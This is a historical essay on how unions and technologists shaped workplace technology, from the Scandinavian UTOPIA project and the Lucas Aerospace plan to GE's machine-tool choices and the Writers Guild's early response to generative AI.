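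Computers were replacing the manual work of making up newspaper pages, and in Britain and the United States the whole occupation seemed likely to disappear. In 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, which represented about 120,000 printers, typesetters and other skilled workers in five countries, started a project with researchers in Sweden and Denmark. It was called UTOPIA, a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from the viewpoint of skilled work. The roughly fifteen participants wanted page-layout and image-processing tools that a skilled graphic worker would control, as a carpenter controls a plane.

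The researchers began with the diagrams and written descriptions that systems designers normally used, but these were too abstract for the graphic workers, so the group built mock-ups. One cardboard box stood in for a laser printer and another for a mouse, which few people had seen at the time. Large drawings on paper, and later projected slides, served as the screen. The workers laid out a page with this equipment as if it were real, and the group changed whatever got in the way. Bauhaus Dessau reproduces photographs of these sessions.

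Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the advantage of "design-by-doing" was that skilled workers could show what they knew without having to put it into words. The mock-ups were a way to bring this unspoken part of a craft into a machine's design, so that the machine would support it.

This became the basis of participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help design it. *Scandinavian Approaches to Participatory Design* (2003) lists three principles that distinguish the Scandinavian version: democracy, attention to the values built into a design, and conflict as a resource. Conflict is a resource because a disagreement, such as one between printers and editors over who decides where a picture goes, shows designers a choice they might otherwise make without noticing.

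### What the newspapers adopted

In 1983 the UTOPIA project published requirement specifications, which set out what graphic workers should demand of new technology and of how companies organized work around it. Lundin reports that unions used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations. Unions could use the specifications even if nobody built the UTOPIA system, so they may have been the project's most practical product.

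Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher that also supplied computers, developed a pilot version of the system based mainly on the group's specification, and some newspapers tested it. Liber ran short of capital before it could finish a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig conclude that the application "was never used", but Kraft and Bansler write that the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet bought the technology. The two accounts are compatible if Aftonbladet bought the pilot and no finished product followed.

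The outcome at Aftonbladet disappointed the designers more than Liber's lack of money did. They had intended the software to accompany a new organization of work in which printers and journalists would cooperate more closely. Aftonbladet kept the software, but its management refused to adopt the new organization, even though the paper was Social Democratic and the designers could hardly have hoped for a friendlier customer. The journalists' union also opposed the experiment.

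UTOPIA also neglected the typists, who had more to lose than the printers. These women retyped journalists' typewritten articles for the typesetting machines, and nobody would need them once journalists had computers. Gunnarson and Lodin argued in 1983 that the typists could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of this idea in the work agreements the project approved. They compare UTOPIA to a guild that protected its own craft at the expense of women and unskilled men. The union had commissioned the research for its own members, and the researchers had mostly accepted the union's view of whose jobs mattered.

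Bjerknes and Bratteteig had worked with nurses in two hospital wards on Florence, a later Norwegian project that tried to avoid this mistake by including doctors and nursing assistants. Florence was much smaller than UTOPIA. It produced a pilot system that one ward kept using after the project ended.

Lundin cites a more encouraging observation from 1990, that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in Britain and the United States. UTOPIA was probably not the main reason, since Swedish unions were already stronger and had laws that supported them, but the requirement specifications may have helped.

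### How much the projects changed

In 1985 an American technology magazine wrote of UTOPIA, "Today Scandinavia, tomorrow, perhaps, the rest of the world". Ehn, the project's leader, quotes the line in *NowHere*. In 1992 Kraft and Bansler told a conference of American designers that the approach had had little effect on daily practice, even in Scandinavian workplaces.

They relied partly on Danish studies of what happened when unions tried to use their rights. Local unions rarely had the time or knowledge to do their own research. Officials gave technology a low priority, and the work often depended on one or two enthusiasts. Employers usually involved workers after making the important decisions. This last finding is the most damaging, because early information was the main point of the technology agreements. A data steward who learns of a system after the company has ordered it can justifiably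 complain but has little chance of changing the design.

The unions also had less leverage than an outsider might expect. Scandinavian labor contracts strictly banned strikes during their term, so a union that disliked a new system mid-contract had to rely on persuasion. Many unionists were used to cooperating with employers and did not want radical researchers to spoil the relationship.

Morten Kyng, who had worked on UTOPIA, defended the approach in 1994. Bansler and Kraft (1994) replied that giving some privileged workers a better choice of tools was worthwhile, but called it "technocratic tinkering" that left employers in control of the pace of work and of whether there would be any work at all. This criticism is fair to UTOPIA's cardboard mock-up of a printer. It is less fair to the projects of the 1970s, since the union at the Norwegian plant won a dispute over weekend overtime, which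 affected when people worked.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig accepted part of the criticism, but pointed out that the early projects had contributed to laws and agreements that still governed workplace computers in 1995. They thought the later projects had gone wrong by giving up on politics. In the 1970s, researchers had worked through unions to change the rules for everybody. From the mid-1980s, they relied more on the conscience of the individual designer, who was supposed to involve users and treat them well. Unlike a doctor or nurse, such a designer had no professional organization to turn to if the employer objected.

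Other participants were less inclined to blame power. In *Co-operative Design*, written twenty years later, Sjögren and Sundblad attributed designers' failure to follow the method mostly to lack of time and insight, not ill will. If they are right, better training and longer schedules would help. At Aftonbladet, though, the designers had explained the new organization of work and offered to help introduce it, but were refused. *Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) urged the field to return to big issues and researchers to act as activists.

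Even the successes depended on conditions that a technologist could not create. Lundin thinks UTOPIA would probably not have happened without state money and friendly publishers. In Norway, nearly every step from Nygaard's lectures to legislation needed the metalworkers' union, which could get a research grant over the employers' objections and had allies in government. Kraft and Bansler doubted that American unions could copy the approach, because unions represented only about 15% of American workers in 1988. An American programmer with Nygaard's convictions could have given the same lectures, but most workplaces had no union to elect a data steward.

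## Engineers inside the union at Lucas Aerospace, 1974 to 1981

The technologists at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft equipment, were already union members, whereas Kristen Nygaard had to look for a union that would listen to him. About 2,000 of the company's employees were engineers, designers, draftsmen and technicians, and they stood to lose their jobs along with the people who built what they designed.

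Lucas Aerospace belonged to Lucas Industries, a profitable multinational that also made car parts. The aerospace company supplied generators, flying controls and fuel systems for aircraft such as Concorde, and about half its work was military. *The Lucas Aerospace Workers' Campaign* (Elliott, 1977) reports that it cut its workforce from 18,000 to about 13,000 between 1970 and 1974. Dave Elliott taught technology at the Open University and was the workers' unpaid adviser, so he wrote as a supporter. Automation was only one reason for the cuts. Smith's *Socially Useful Production* also points to foreign competition and a series of government-subsidized mergers.

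### A committee across thirteen unions

The employees belonged to thirteen unions, and management preferred to deal with them separately, plant by plant. In 1969 shop stewards from different plants began to meet, and their meetings grew into the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee, which brought together manual and white-collar workers from all 17 sites. Each site had one vote, and the committee's decisions went back to the sites as recommendations. In 1972 management locked out workers at Burnley, the largest site, over a pay dispute. The workers occupied the factory and won with the help of action at other sites.

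Mike Cooley, one of the committee's leading members, was an Irishman who had studied engineering in Germany and joined Lucas as a design engineer in 1962. The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary* (2020) notes that he chaired the local branch of TASS, the technical section of the engineering workers' union.

In 1974 the committee set up a Science and Technology Advisory Service to give members "an early warning" about new machines and processes. The service would assess each one for lost skills, faster work, shift work and physical hazards, and suggest terms to negotiate or, if necessary, that members refuse to work with it. Where members lacked the knowledge, the committee would ask sympathetic outside scientists. Reuther had wanted something similar from his science-labor foundation, but at Lucas most of the experts were already members.

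The service could only help the unions respond to what management introduced, and was little use against a canceled aircraft project or a decision to invest in France or Brazil. In November 1974 a delegation from the committee met Tony Benn, the minister for industry in the new Labour government, to discuss nationalizing the company. Benn told them that more aerospace cuts were likely and suggested that they think about other products.

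### Letters, a questionnaire and 150 products

Ernie Scarbrow, the committee's secretary, wrote to outside experts and organizations for ideas, including people who had campaigned for years for "alternative technology". Smith counts 180 letters and Elliott 150, but they agree that only three people sent anything useful. Elliott, one of the three, proposed renewable energy and energy-saving equipment. Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College suggested machines for working at a distance, and Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic suggested a vehicle for both road and rail. Unlike the union officials Wiener had found too busy for a technologist's warning, this union had asked technologists for help.

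The stewards had more success with their own members. They handed out a questionnaire about each plant's machines and skills and what else people could make with them. Teams at each site worked on the answers, and the committee circulated technical reviews to keep the discussion going. Many members also had opinions about training and how management organized the work.

After about a year the committee had a plan of a thousand pages or more, covering some 150 products. A summary, the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee's *Corporate Plan* (1976), gives the plan's two aims as protecting members' jobs and making things that were "socially useful to the community at large". The products included kidney machines, heat pumps, wind generators, extra brakes for coaches and a simple cart for children with spina bifida. The committee also wanted designers and manual workers to form teams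 on more equal terms, and the company to retrain workers during slack periods instead of laying them off.

The committee estimated that about half the products could make a profit and that the rest met a need but would not yet be profitable. It feared that management would take the profitable ideas and drop the others, so it showed management only an outline with twelve products. It chose products that needed several plants to cooperate, so that management could not reward one site and close another.

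### The hybrid engine and the road-rail vehicle

The plan's hybrid vehicle had a petrol engine, a generator, batteries and an electric motor. The engine ran at a constant speed and only charged the batteries, while the motor drove the wheels. In an ordinary car the engine drives the wheels, so it must be powerful enough for hills and acceleration, and it wastes fuel when it idles or changes speed.

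A delivery van might need 10 kilowatts on average but 40 to pull away from a stop. An ordinary van would need a 40-kilowatt engine. A hybrid's engine could supply just over 10, to allow for losses, because batteries would provide the other 30 for the few seconds it took to pull away. Engineers could then tune the small engine for a single speed, which would reduce fuel use and pollution. The van would have to carry heavy batteries, but unlike a purely electric van it could keep going when they ran down.

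The road-rail vehicle was meant to make railways cheaper to build. Steel wheels roll easily on steel rails but grip them poorly, so trains can climb only gentle slopes, and builders have to cut through hills or go around them. A light vehicle with rubber wheels could climb more steeply, so its track could follow the land. It could also leave the rails and finish the journey by road. The committee thought the vehicle would be particularly useful in developing countries. The committee and Fletcher's polytechnic had a prototype built and tested.

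### What Cooley thought computers took from designers

Cooley also feared that computer-aided design would stop people in the drawing office from imagining a thing before it was made. He made this case in *Architect or Bee?* (1980) and repeated much of it in an article for engineers, *Human Centred Systems* (Cooley, 1987). The book's title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that a bee's cells put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect has imagined the building before it exists.

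Cooley compared the effect of computers on designers to what Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" had done to manual workers. Taylor wanted managers to do the thinking and give workers exact instructions. For decades this gave designers more interesting work, because the planning moved from the workshop to their offices. Cooley thought that once designers worked at expensive computers, employers would want to keep the computers busy and would start to time and divide up design work too.

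Supporters of the new systems answered that the computer would do the routine calculations and leave people free to be creative. Cooley replied that nobody can separate a designer's work so neatly. Suppose a designer doing a routine stress calculation for a bracket notices that one corner carries almost no load, and changes the shape. If a computer had done the calculation and given her only a pass or a fail, she might have missed the improvement.

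Cooley also objected to the pace of the work. His union had found mechanical designers whose rate of decision-making had risen by about 1,900%, and he cited experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40% in the first hour and 70 to 80% in the second. He doesn't explain how the experimenters measured efficiency. Losses that large would have made the equipment a poor purchase, so they were probably not typical of the systems that firms kept buying.

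Cooley's best example was HARNESS, a program for designing buildings. It stored a set of ready-made elements, which the architect could arrange around a corridor or other route but could not alter. He called it a sophisticated "Lego" set. Architects in local government reported that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design jobs, because employers thought they had lost their skill. This evidence is secondhand, from a professional meeting. A union could easily overlook such harm, because the architects had kept their jobs and would discover it only when they tried to leave.

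Cooley did not want to ban computers from design. He admired the work of the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock, who thought a program could either break design into simple choices that someone with less training could make, or help an engineer who still had to understand the system. Rosenbrock built the second kind, for engineers who design control systems such as autopilots. His program calculated and graphed how stable a proposed system would be, how fast it would respond and how badly a disturbance would upset it. The engineer studied the graphs, decided what to change and tried again.

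Cooley wanted the same for manual workers. A skilled machinist could use a joystick to "cut" a picture of the part on a screen, and the computer would turn those movements into instructions for the machine. The machinist would not have to learn a programming language or wait for instructions from an office. Several products in the Lucas plan followed this principle. With remote-handling equipment, for example, a worker could repair an undersea oil rig without diving but would still need repair skills.

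Large companies and funding bodies showed little interest in such machines. Cooley attributed this to politics, but there was also a commercial reason. Managers could budget for the lower wages they expected from a program that less trained people could use, while the value of a designer's judgment was hard to estimate before something went wrong. Cooley acknowledged that researchers still had to establish whether the harm came from computer-aided design itself or from the way employers introduced it.

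### The company's case and the stewards' answer

Lucas Aerospace replied to the plan in April 1976. It said only products it could make efficiently and profitably would keep jobs secure in a market economy, and that its strengths were in aerospace and defense. It rejected the idea that aircraft were not socially useful, saying people needed civil aircraft for business and pleasure and the country needed military ones for its defense. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) notes that the company also said recent defense cuts had hardly affected it. Managers offered to discuss some of the ideas with representatives at each plant, but would not negotiate with the committee.

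The stewards answered that aerospace had already failed to protect 5,000 jobs. They could also cite a case in which they had known the market better than management. In 1975 the company wanted to stop making ball screws for industrial customers at its Hemel Hempstead plant, which threatened 480 jobs. (A ball screw turns rotation into precise straight-line movement.) Management said the business was unprofitable and that sales had fallen by nearly 30% in two years. In a 40-page market study, the stewards argued that the market was booming, that Lucas made the best ball screws available, and that customers' orders had gone unanswered for months. The workers also banned overtime and threatened to occupy the plant. Management backed down and nobody lost a job, though it is impossible to tell how much the study contributed and how much the threat did.

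The case for the new products was weaker. The stewards had shown that Lucas could make them, but not that enough people would buy them at a price that covered the cost. They regarded marketing as the company's responsibility, and expected many of the customers to be hospitals, councils and government departments, whose budgets the stewards did not control. Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, warned that entering a new market often took years of heavy investment, and that a large-scale switch from military work would take about five years. He also worried that new jobs at Lucas would take work from people at firms that already made such products. In 1982 the reviewer Grahame Thompson, whom McLoughlin quotes, thought the stewards should have concentrated on a few marketable products.

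In January 1977, managers at Burnley agreed to try one of the proposals by developing two prototype heat pumps that ran on natural gas. The units later went on trial in council houses in Milton Keynes. Full production would have needed other plants, but the company's central management did not offer them.

### Ministers, union officials and the closures

In February 1977 the company announced that it had 1,100 more workers than it needed. The workforce banned overtime, refused to move certain parts between plants and threatened to strike. By November nobody had been laid off. Science for the People's *The Lucas Plan* reports the surviving stewards' view that the plan helped them win such fights by raising morale and attracting public support.

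The committee needed more than this from the government, but Benn had moved to another ministry in 1975, and his successors kept telling the committee to go through the official unions, which did not want to help. An official at the Trades Union Congress, the national federation, wrote the committee an encouraging letter, then withdrew his support when a member union complained. The confederation of engineering unions said its rules barred it from recognizing such committees. Cooley's own union, TASS, had used some of the plan's ideas in a pay claim, but in 1978 it told its offices that the plan was not official policy. The stewards had gained strength against the company by joining thirteen unions at plant level, but in doing so they had bypassed the national officials whom ministers listened to.

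Ministers were cautious because the stewards were openly asking for less military work. McLoughlin's research in government files shows that ministers valued the defense industry for its jobs and exports.

In 1978 the company announced plans to close plants in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry. The government offered about £8 million in grants and new buildings for replacement factories at Liverpool and Bradford, which were to provide at least 900 jobs. In a parliamentary debate in February 1979, recorded in Hansard's *Lucas Aerospace*, Huckfield conceded that jobs would still be lost overall. He praised the stewards' plan, but when an MP asked for a feasibility study of its products, he promised only to pass on the request.

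The confederation had by then formed a working party that included some of the stewards. The working party reported that managers at some sites had ordered staff to withhold all information, and that the company had secretly decided to move more production abroad. The union engineers understood the company's products as well as anyone, but they had no access to its investment plans.

The company, the unions and the government held talks two days after the debate but made little progress. Labour lost the election that May, and the new Conservative government had no interest in the plan. One Labour MP put the workforce at about 11,000 by then, a figure he said the company disputed.

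### Cooley's dismissal and the later products

Lucas fired Cooley in 1980, according to Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley*, or in 1981, according to *Looking Back*, an essay on the plan. The company complained that he spent too much time on union business and the concerns of society. Hansard (1980) records that in April 1980 an MP asked whether the government would withdraw a loan because Lucas had reportedly sacked the coordinator of the engineering confederation's committee there. The MP did not name the coordinator. A minister replied that any such dismissal would be a matter for management and workforce.

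He became technology director of the Greater London Enterprise Board, which was set up to create jobs. It supported workshops where community groups and polytechnics developed products together. The board was also the prime contractor and coordinator of a European project, with nine partners in three countries, to design a computerized manufacturing system that relied on skilled workers.

Palmer (2020) writes in *Mike Cooley obituary* that commercial companies in other countries later produced some of the plan's prototypes. Lucas itself built a five-seat hybrid car, which Harding, Phillips and Hammond (1983) describe in *The Lucas Hybrid Electric Car*. They expected it to travel about 40 miles in town on its batteries, and it had a petrol engine and generator for longer journeys. The stewards' engineering was evidently sound, though Huckfield had pointed out in 1979 that government departments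 were already working on many of the same technologies. Hybrid cars and heat pumps eventually found large markets, but well after Huckfield's five years and decades after the workers in Liverpool and Bradford needed the jobs.

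## Machinists, engineers and the design of machine tools in the United States, 1970s and 1980s

Cooley wanted skilled machinists to program their own machines. Engineers at General Electric had demonstrated something close to this in Schenectady in 1947, but the company sold only one complete system. David Noble, a historian at MIT, interviewed the engineers some thirty years later to find out why. Noble meant his book, *Forces of Production*, as a contribution to the labor movement. He wanted to show workers that people with power had chosen the machines in their factories, and that a shift in power could lead to different ones.

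### A recording or a program

Machine tools cut metal parts. A skilled machinist decides how fast to feed the metal into the cutter, how deep to cut and when to stop and measure. Record-playback and numerical control both stored a machine's movements on tape so that it could repeat them, but differed in who put the movements there.

With record-playback, a machinist reads the blueprint and makes the first part in the usual way while a recorder stores the machine's movements on tape. For a curved part, the machinist may guide a stylus around a template. Someone can then remove mistakes and pauses from the recording. The machine follows the tape to make more copies of the part, and a less skilled operator loads and unloads it.

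With numerical control, a programmer in an office studies the blueprint, imagines every cut and describes it in numbers, which a punched tape carries to the machine. The programmer must then test the tape on the machine and correct it. An operator loads and unloads the machine, but no machinist helps make the tape.

If the cutter starts to chatter in one corner of a bracket, a machinist making a recording hears it and slows the feed, so the tape includes the slower feed. A programmer has to foresee the chatter or discover it when the test part comes out rough. But if a later piece of metal is harder than the first, either tape will be wrong, and someone at the machine has to notice. Noble points out that most designers of both systems overlooked this need.

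Record-playback would not have saved most machinists' jobs. Harry Palmer, a manager at General Electric, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". But every new part needed a new recording, so a union could have argued that programming was still its members' work. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant with Britain's Trades Union Congress, found that machinists kept their old pay scale and control of automatic machines only where they made recordings or set the program by hand. He found just six record-playback machines and did not expect employers to leave such decisions on the shop floor for long.

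### Control, cost and accuracy

Noble thought managers preferred numerical control because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office. General Electric had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and its executives were determined to regain control of their plants. Earl Troup, a company engineer, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control while numerical control gave control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Bethlehem Steel had asked General Electric for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were limiting output, for example to eight finished rolls a day. John Dutcher, who designed the machine, said record-playback could not have solved that problem. He may have overstated this, since his colleagues planned to play tapes back faster than machinists had recorded them.

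The Air Force wanted aircraft parts so complex that the cutter had to move along five axes at once, which no machinist could do by hand. It paid MIT to develop numerical control and helped aircraft companies buy it. According to Palmer, General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after accepting a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment.

The Air Force therefore had a technical reason for its choice, and other customers had technical complaints. A recording copied any error in the template. The motors that positioned the machine also introduced small errors, once during recording and again during playback. The system had about 200 electronic tubes and looked unfinished. After The New York Review of Books reviewed Noble's book, a specialist in numerical control wrote to the magazine that his argument "just does not work" for the machine tool industry. Science for the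 People's *Technology and Productivity* argued from the left that firms choose whatever is most profitable, and that small shops, which can't count on steady orders for the same parts, may prefer an alternative to numerical control.

Noble answered the technical complaints. The recordings were accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as accurate as the template-following machines then on sale, and machinists could already make more than 90% of the parts industry needed. MIT's programming system required professional mathematicians and the largest computers available. Even Thomas Edwards, whom the Air Force had assigned to monitor the MIT project, argued in 1951 that recording would probably be much cheaper.

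Small shops would have been the best test of the two explanations. They spent their own money and had little use for five-axis cutting, so they should have bought record-playback if it was cheaper. But General Electric dealt only with the companies that built machine tools, and Palmer thought the shops never heard of the system. Employers did adopt record-playback for industrial robots, which suggests that they did not object in principle to recording a worker's movements. The Air Force's needs explain why it paid for numerical control. General Electric's reasons for giving up on other customers are less clear. The engineers' remarks about control are good evidence for Noble's view, but the company also had almost no orders.

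### What the builders told the unions

The machinists in Schenectady could not have demanded record-playback because they didn't know about it. "We didn't go tell the union about the project," said Lowell Holmes, who led the work. The best-known warning about the machine came from Kurt Vonnegut, a company publicist whose novel *Player Piano* was based on it.

In 1960 F. P. Caruthers's company introduced the Specialmatic, a numerical control he had designed for operators to program themselves. At that year's Machine Tool Show he urged the UAW to press employers to use it, arguing that it would protect jobs and keep control of production on the shop floor. Caruthers had a product to sell, but unlike Wiener in his letter, he gave the union a specific machine it could ask an employer to buy. The UAW apparently never raised the Specialmatic in negotiations.

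The UAW was already fighting General Motors over who should program such machines. The company had installed a tape-controlled drill at a Detroit plant and given the programming to an engineer outside the union. The UAW argued that toolmakers had always planned this kind of work. In 1961 an arbitrator agreed, and General Motors had to return considerable work to union members. A few years later the UAW failed to keep the programming of similar machines for its members at Ford. The Specialmatic would have strengthened the union's case because its designer meant the operator to program it, and an employer can hardly argue that programming such a machine belongs in an office.

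### Operators without foremen at Lynn

At its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, General Electric put operators of numerically controlled lathes in a lower pay grade than operators of ordinary lathes. The company conceded after a 28-day strike in early 1965, but the new lathes kept producing too much scrap and standing idle too often. Operators had to interrupt the tape to allow for worn tools and rough castings, and supervisors accused them of slowing production. Some operators replied that they would work like button-pushers if they were treated that way.

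In the fall of 1968 managers began the Pilot Program, with seven lathes and 21 operators on three shifts. Each shift had a leader but no foreman. The operators received a 10% bonus, flexible lunch breaks, classes in numerical control and an 18-minute overlap between shifts to hand over their work. They helped to correct tapes, repair fixtures and inspect parts. The company was abolishing piecework in the same building, and hoped the program would make the loss easier for workers to accept. Local 201 of the electrical workers' union joined mainly for the bonus, and hoped to spread the program through the plant.

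In June 1970 the operators took over scheduling and paperwork as well. Noble reports that output and machine use rose immediately. The union later cited figures from the program's manager, Austin De Groat, showing a net saving of $190,000. In 1971 the company extended the program to all sixty or so people working with the numerically controlled machines and paid a bonus of 16% to the original members and 10% to the newcomers.

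In July 1972, however, the company said it had found no improvement in machine use or quality. It measured machine use as the share of working time that the tape was running the machine, so operators lowered the score when they stopped the tape to save a part or set up the machine for a new job. The company had no reliable figures from before the program, and the plant had since begun making new engine parts, so neither side could prove its case.

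In 1974 one manager estimated that the program cost $800,000 a year. He must have included many costs besides the 16% bonus, because paying it to all sixty members would have cost that much only if each earned more than $80,000 a year, far more than a machinist earned then. Noble doesn't say what the other costs were.

That spring the company brought back fixed lunch breaks and the foremen, and in 1975 it ended the program. It phased out the bonuses by 1979. For years, operators had asked for a permanent higher pay grade to match their new duties, but the final agreement left them in the old grade and did not mention the duties.

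Noble concluded that General Electric had put power ahead of production. A memorandum from May 1971, more than a year before the company presented its disappointing figures, supports his conclusion. In it, a corporate manager worried about the long-range implications of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant". But the manager also asked whether the company was paying too much. Workers on ordinary machines wanted to join too, so even a manager who cared only about money had reason to stop before the bonus spread.

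### The machinists' Technology Bill of Rights

Noble's research reached unions when some were looking for technical help. Inspired partly by the Norwegian metalworkers and the Lucas stewards, Local 201 set up a committee on new technology, and toolmakers at Ford's River Rouge plant organized a similar effort. Unions also found allies among technical staff at universities, such as Harley Shaiken, a research fellow at MIT who wrote a book about how the UAW and Ford had dealt with computer-controlled machines. In 1983 Noble published a series of articles on union strategy in the journal *democracy*. Workers also shared their knowledge with scientists. Emspak (1981), a machinist at General Electric's plant in Wilmington, Massachusetts, and a member of Local 201's executive board, wrote about the company's robots in *Guess Who's Stealing Your Dinner*, an article for a magazine published by politically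 active scientists.

The International Association of Machinists went further and formed a standing group of scientists and engineers who worked with union members on technical possibilities and tactics. This was close to the permanent arrangement Reuther had wanted, but it served only one union. Noble doesn't name the scientists and engineers, and it is unclear how much they told machinists about systems still in development. The union had about a million members. William Winpisinger, its president from 1977 to 1989, often testified before Congress, according to FRASER's *Winpisinger, William W. (William Wayne), 1924-1997*.

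In July 1981 Winpisinger told a House subcommittee that employers were replacing machinists with low-skilled operators and a few specialists, and that government training and defense programs were encouraging this without consulting labor. The International Association of Machinists' *Workers' Technology Bill of Rights* (1983) set out ten demands as changes to federal labor law.

The union wanted employers to use new technology in ways that created jobs, to share the savings with workers, and to shorten hours without cutting incomes. Under its proposals, employers would pay a "replacement tax" on machines that displaced workers and so reduced public revenue. Displaced workers would have a right to retraining and another job. American industry would get new technology before it was exported.

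The demands also called for new machines to improve skills and working conditions without endangering workers or the environment. Employers would not be allowed to use the machines to monitor individuals, and could keep records on workers' health, politics, finances or family life only in rare cases. In plants that made military goods, workers would be able to bargain over committees to find civilian uses for the technology, an idea similar to the Lucas plan.

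The machinists' most ambitious demand was an "absolute right" to take part in every stage of management's deliberations that might lead to new technology or a plant closing. They wanted a say while managers were still deciding whether to have a new system, earlier than Norwegian data stewards, who had a say once management was planning one.

Congress did not pass the bill of rights, and only a legislature could have imposed the tax. The machinists could have put many of the other demands to employers directly, but there is little record of which ones, if any, they won in contracts. The UAW had bargained for advance notice and company-paid retraining years earlier, so similar clauses in a later machinists' contract would not necessarily have come from the bill. It was also a bad time to ask for so much, because a recession had weakened unions and made members afraid for their jobs.

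Noble admired these efforts but doubted they would succeed. The machinists were willing to accept new technology on conditions, but he thought workers were too weak to impose any. He urged workers to oppose the new machines in their existing form, at least to buy time. But a union too weak to set conditions for a machine would probably have been too weak to keep it out. His argument against relying on better designs, such as record-playback, was stronger. The Lynn operators had shown they could do more with the machines they already had, and they lost their new responsibilities anyway.

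### What the work cost

Noble studied the technology but had not built any of it. The Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble* recalls that he called himself a scholar, a journalist and an activist. Shaiken also contributed research here, while Holmes and Caruthers were builders. Noble could explain to a union why employers decades earlier had chosen one machine over another, but he had no inside knowledge of what General Electric would sell next.

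David Noble wrote in 2010 that MIT had fired him in 1984 for writing *Forces of Production*. The Smithsonian Institution had borrowed him from MIT as its curator of automation and labor, and he said it fired him too, for organizing an exhibition based partly on the book. He was a party to the dispute, so his account alone does not establish MIT's reasons.

Most of the builders in his book lost their projects. General Electric moved Holmes to other work around 1950. He thought this was probably to stop him from spending more money. He hadn't warned workers, so that wasn't the reason. John Parsons, who had first proposed numerical control to the Air Force, later called for a halt to all new technological development so that society could absorb what it already had. The editor of *American Machinist*, a trade journal, warned him that readers might think he was a bit crazy.

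## Hollywood writers and generative AI, 2021 to 2026

General Electric's engineers never told the union in Schenectady about record-playback. About seventy years later, people working on AI writing tools freely demonstrated the tools to Hollywood writers because they wanted customers, investors or podcast guests. Although they did not intend these demonstrations as warnings, one screenwriter took them that way and called his union.

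His union was the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which has an eastern and a western branch and represents about 11,500 film and television writers. It negotiates a single contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for more than 350 producers, including Netflix, Disney and Amazon. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) explains that the contract sets minimum pay and that established writers negotiate for more. The contract in force when ChatGPT appeared expired on May 1, 2023.

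### From a demonstration to a demand

The screenwriter, John August, also runs a small software company that makes a screenwriting app. In *My history with AI*, August (2023) described what he saw and whom he told, with dates.

In August 2021 a friend introduced the screenwriter John August to Amit Gupta, who was starting a company called Sudowrite. Gupta's app was a web page with a text box and buttons that rewrote or expanded whatever the user typed. August found it primitive but startling. If Gupta could build it, he thought, so could companies with "no qualms about replacing writers". August's company made a small investment in Sudowrite, which lists him as an adviser. He says he stopped using the app after a few weeks and never made any money from it. The investment gave him a reason to speak well of such tools, which makes his later push for limits on them more persuasive. But he mentions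 no conversation with the guild about AI for almost a year.

In June 2022 Stephen Follows, a film data analyst, invited August onto a podcast. Follows and a theoretical physicist, Eliel Camargo-Molina, were trying to write a screenplay with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. August thought the scenes were worse than a first-year film student's, but he was alarmed that the producer paying for the project had signed the guild's contract. He wondered who the writer of such a script would be, who would get the credit, and whether anyone could own the copyright.

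In another episode, *We Show It to a Pro*, Follows and Camargo-Molina demonstrated GPT-3 to Dave Reynolds, a co-writer of *Finding Nemo*. They had told him almost nothing beforehand so they could record his reaction. Reynolds asked for a romantic comedy about a dyslexic baker who falls for a woman he is allergic to, and GPT-3 produced five ideas, including one called "Flour Power". He said it was one of his better development meetings in a while. He also thought studios would love GPT-3, since writers hoping for a job often did this kind of work for free. Follows told Reynolds that he had yet to see a writer's task that an AI would not eventually be able to do. This was as blunt as anything in Wiener's letter, but Follows was speaking to a guest and an audience, and had no proposal for the guild.

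August called the guild's staff in early July to ask how the existing rules would treat such a script. The board of the western branch set up a committee, which recommended a contract proposal. August said the proposal came up as an addition to the guild's bargaining demands in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some negotiators wondered whether it was too early.

Other participants remember AI becoming an issue later. David Goodman, who co-chaired the negotiating committee, told Brookings that the leadership paid almost no attention to it until late winter. /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays* quotes another negotiator, Greg Iwinski, who said members raised the subject at every meeting until the guild took it up. These accounts fit August's account if the committee had a proposal by November but few people cared about it before they had tried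 ChatGPT. In Disconnect's *The act of writing is not typing* (2023), John Lopez, a writer and producer, supports August on the main point, recalling that he volunteered after ChatGPT came out and found a committee already at work.

The guild would probably have demanded something on AI even without August, since Lopez and many other members were soon asking for it. August's calls gave the guild a head start of nearly five months. The time mattered because the proposal depended on two technical contract terms, "literary material" and "source material", which few people trying out ChatGPT would have thought about.

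### What AI insiders told the writers

There is no documented case of an AI researcher formally briefing the writers' or the actors' union. The closest case involves Lopez, whose friends worked on AI in Silicon Valley and had been showing him their tools before ChatGPT. He told the guild what he had learned only after ChatGPT's release. The committee's other sources were links on Twitter, its own experiments with chatbots and the technical background of John Rogers, a television writer who had trained as a physicist. Lopez does not name his friends, and it is unclear whether they knew he was passing their information to a union.

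The AI companies' publicity reached far more writers. Coyle (2023) reported in *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had invited people to imagine using AI to rewrite the ending of *Game of Thrones*. Goodman remembered AI developers boasting that the next version would be more than twice as good. They were advertising a product, but to a writer with a contract about to expire, it sounded like a warning that AI would take their job.

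The best-known insider was an OpenAI scientist who spoke to a childhood friend, the screenwriter and guild member Simon Rich. Rich calls the scientist Dan. A catalog summary of *I Am Code*, a book that Rich and two others edited from one model's output, dates Dan's first demonstration to a wedding in early 2022. In August 2023, Rich published an essay in TIME, *The AI Jokes That Give Me Nightmares*, telling other writers what he had seen.

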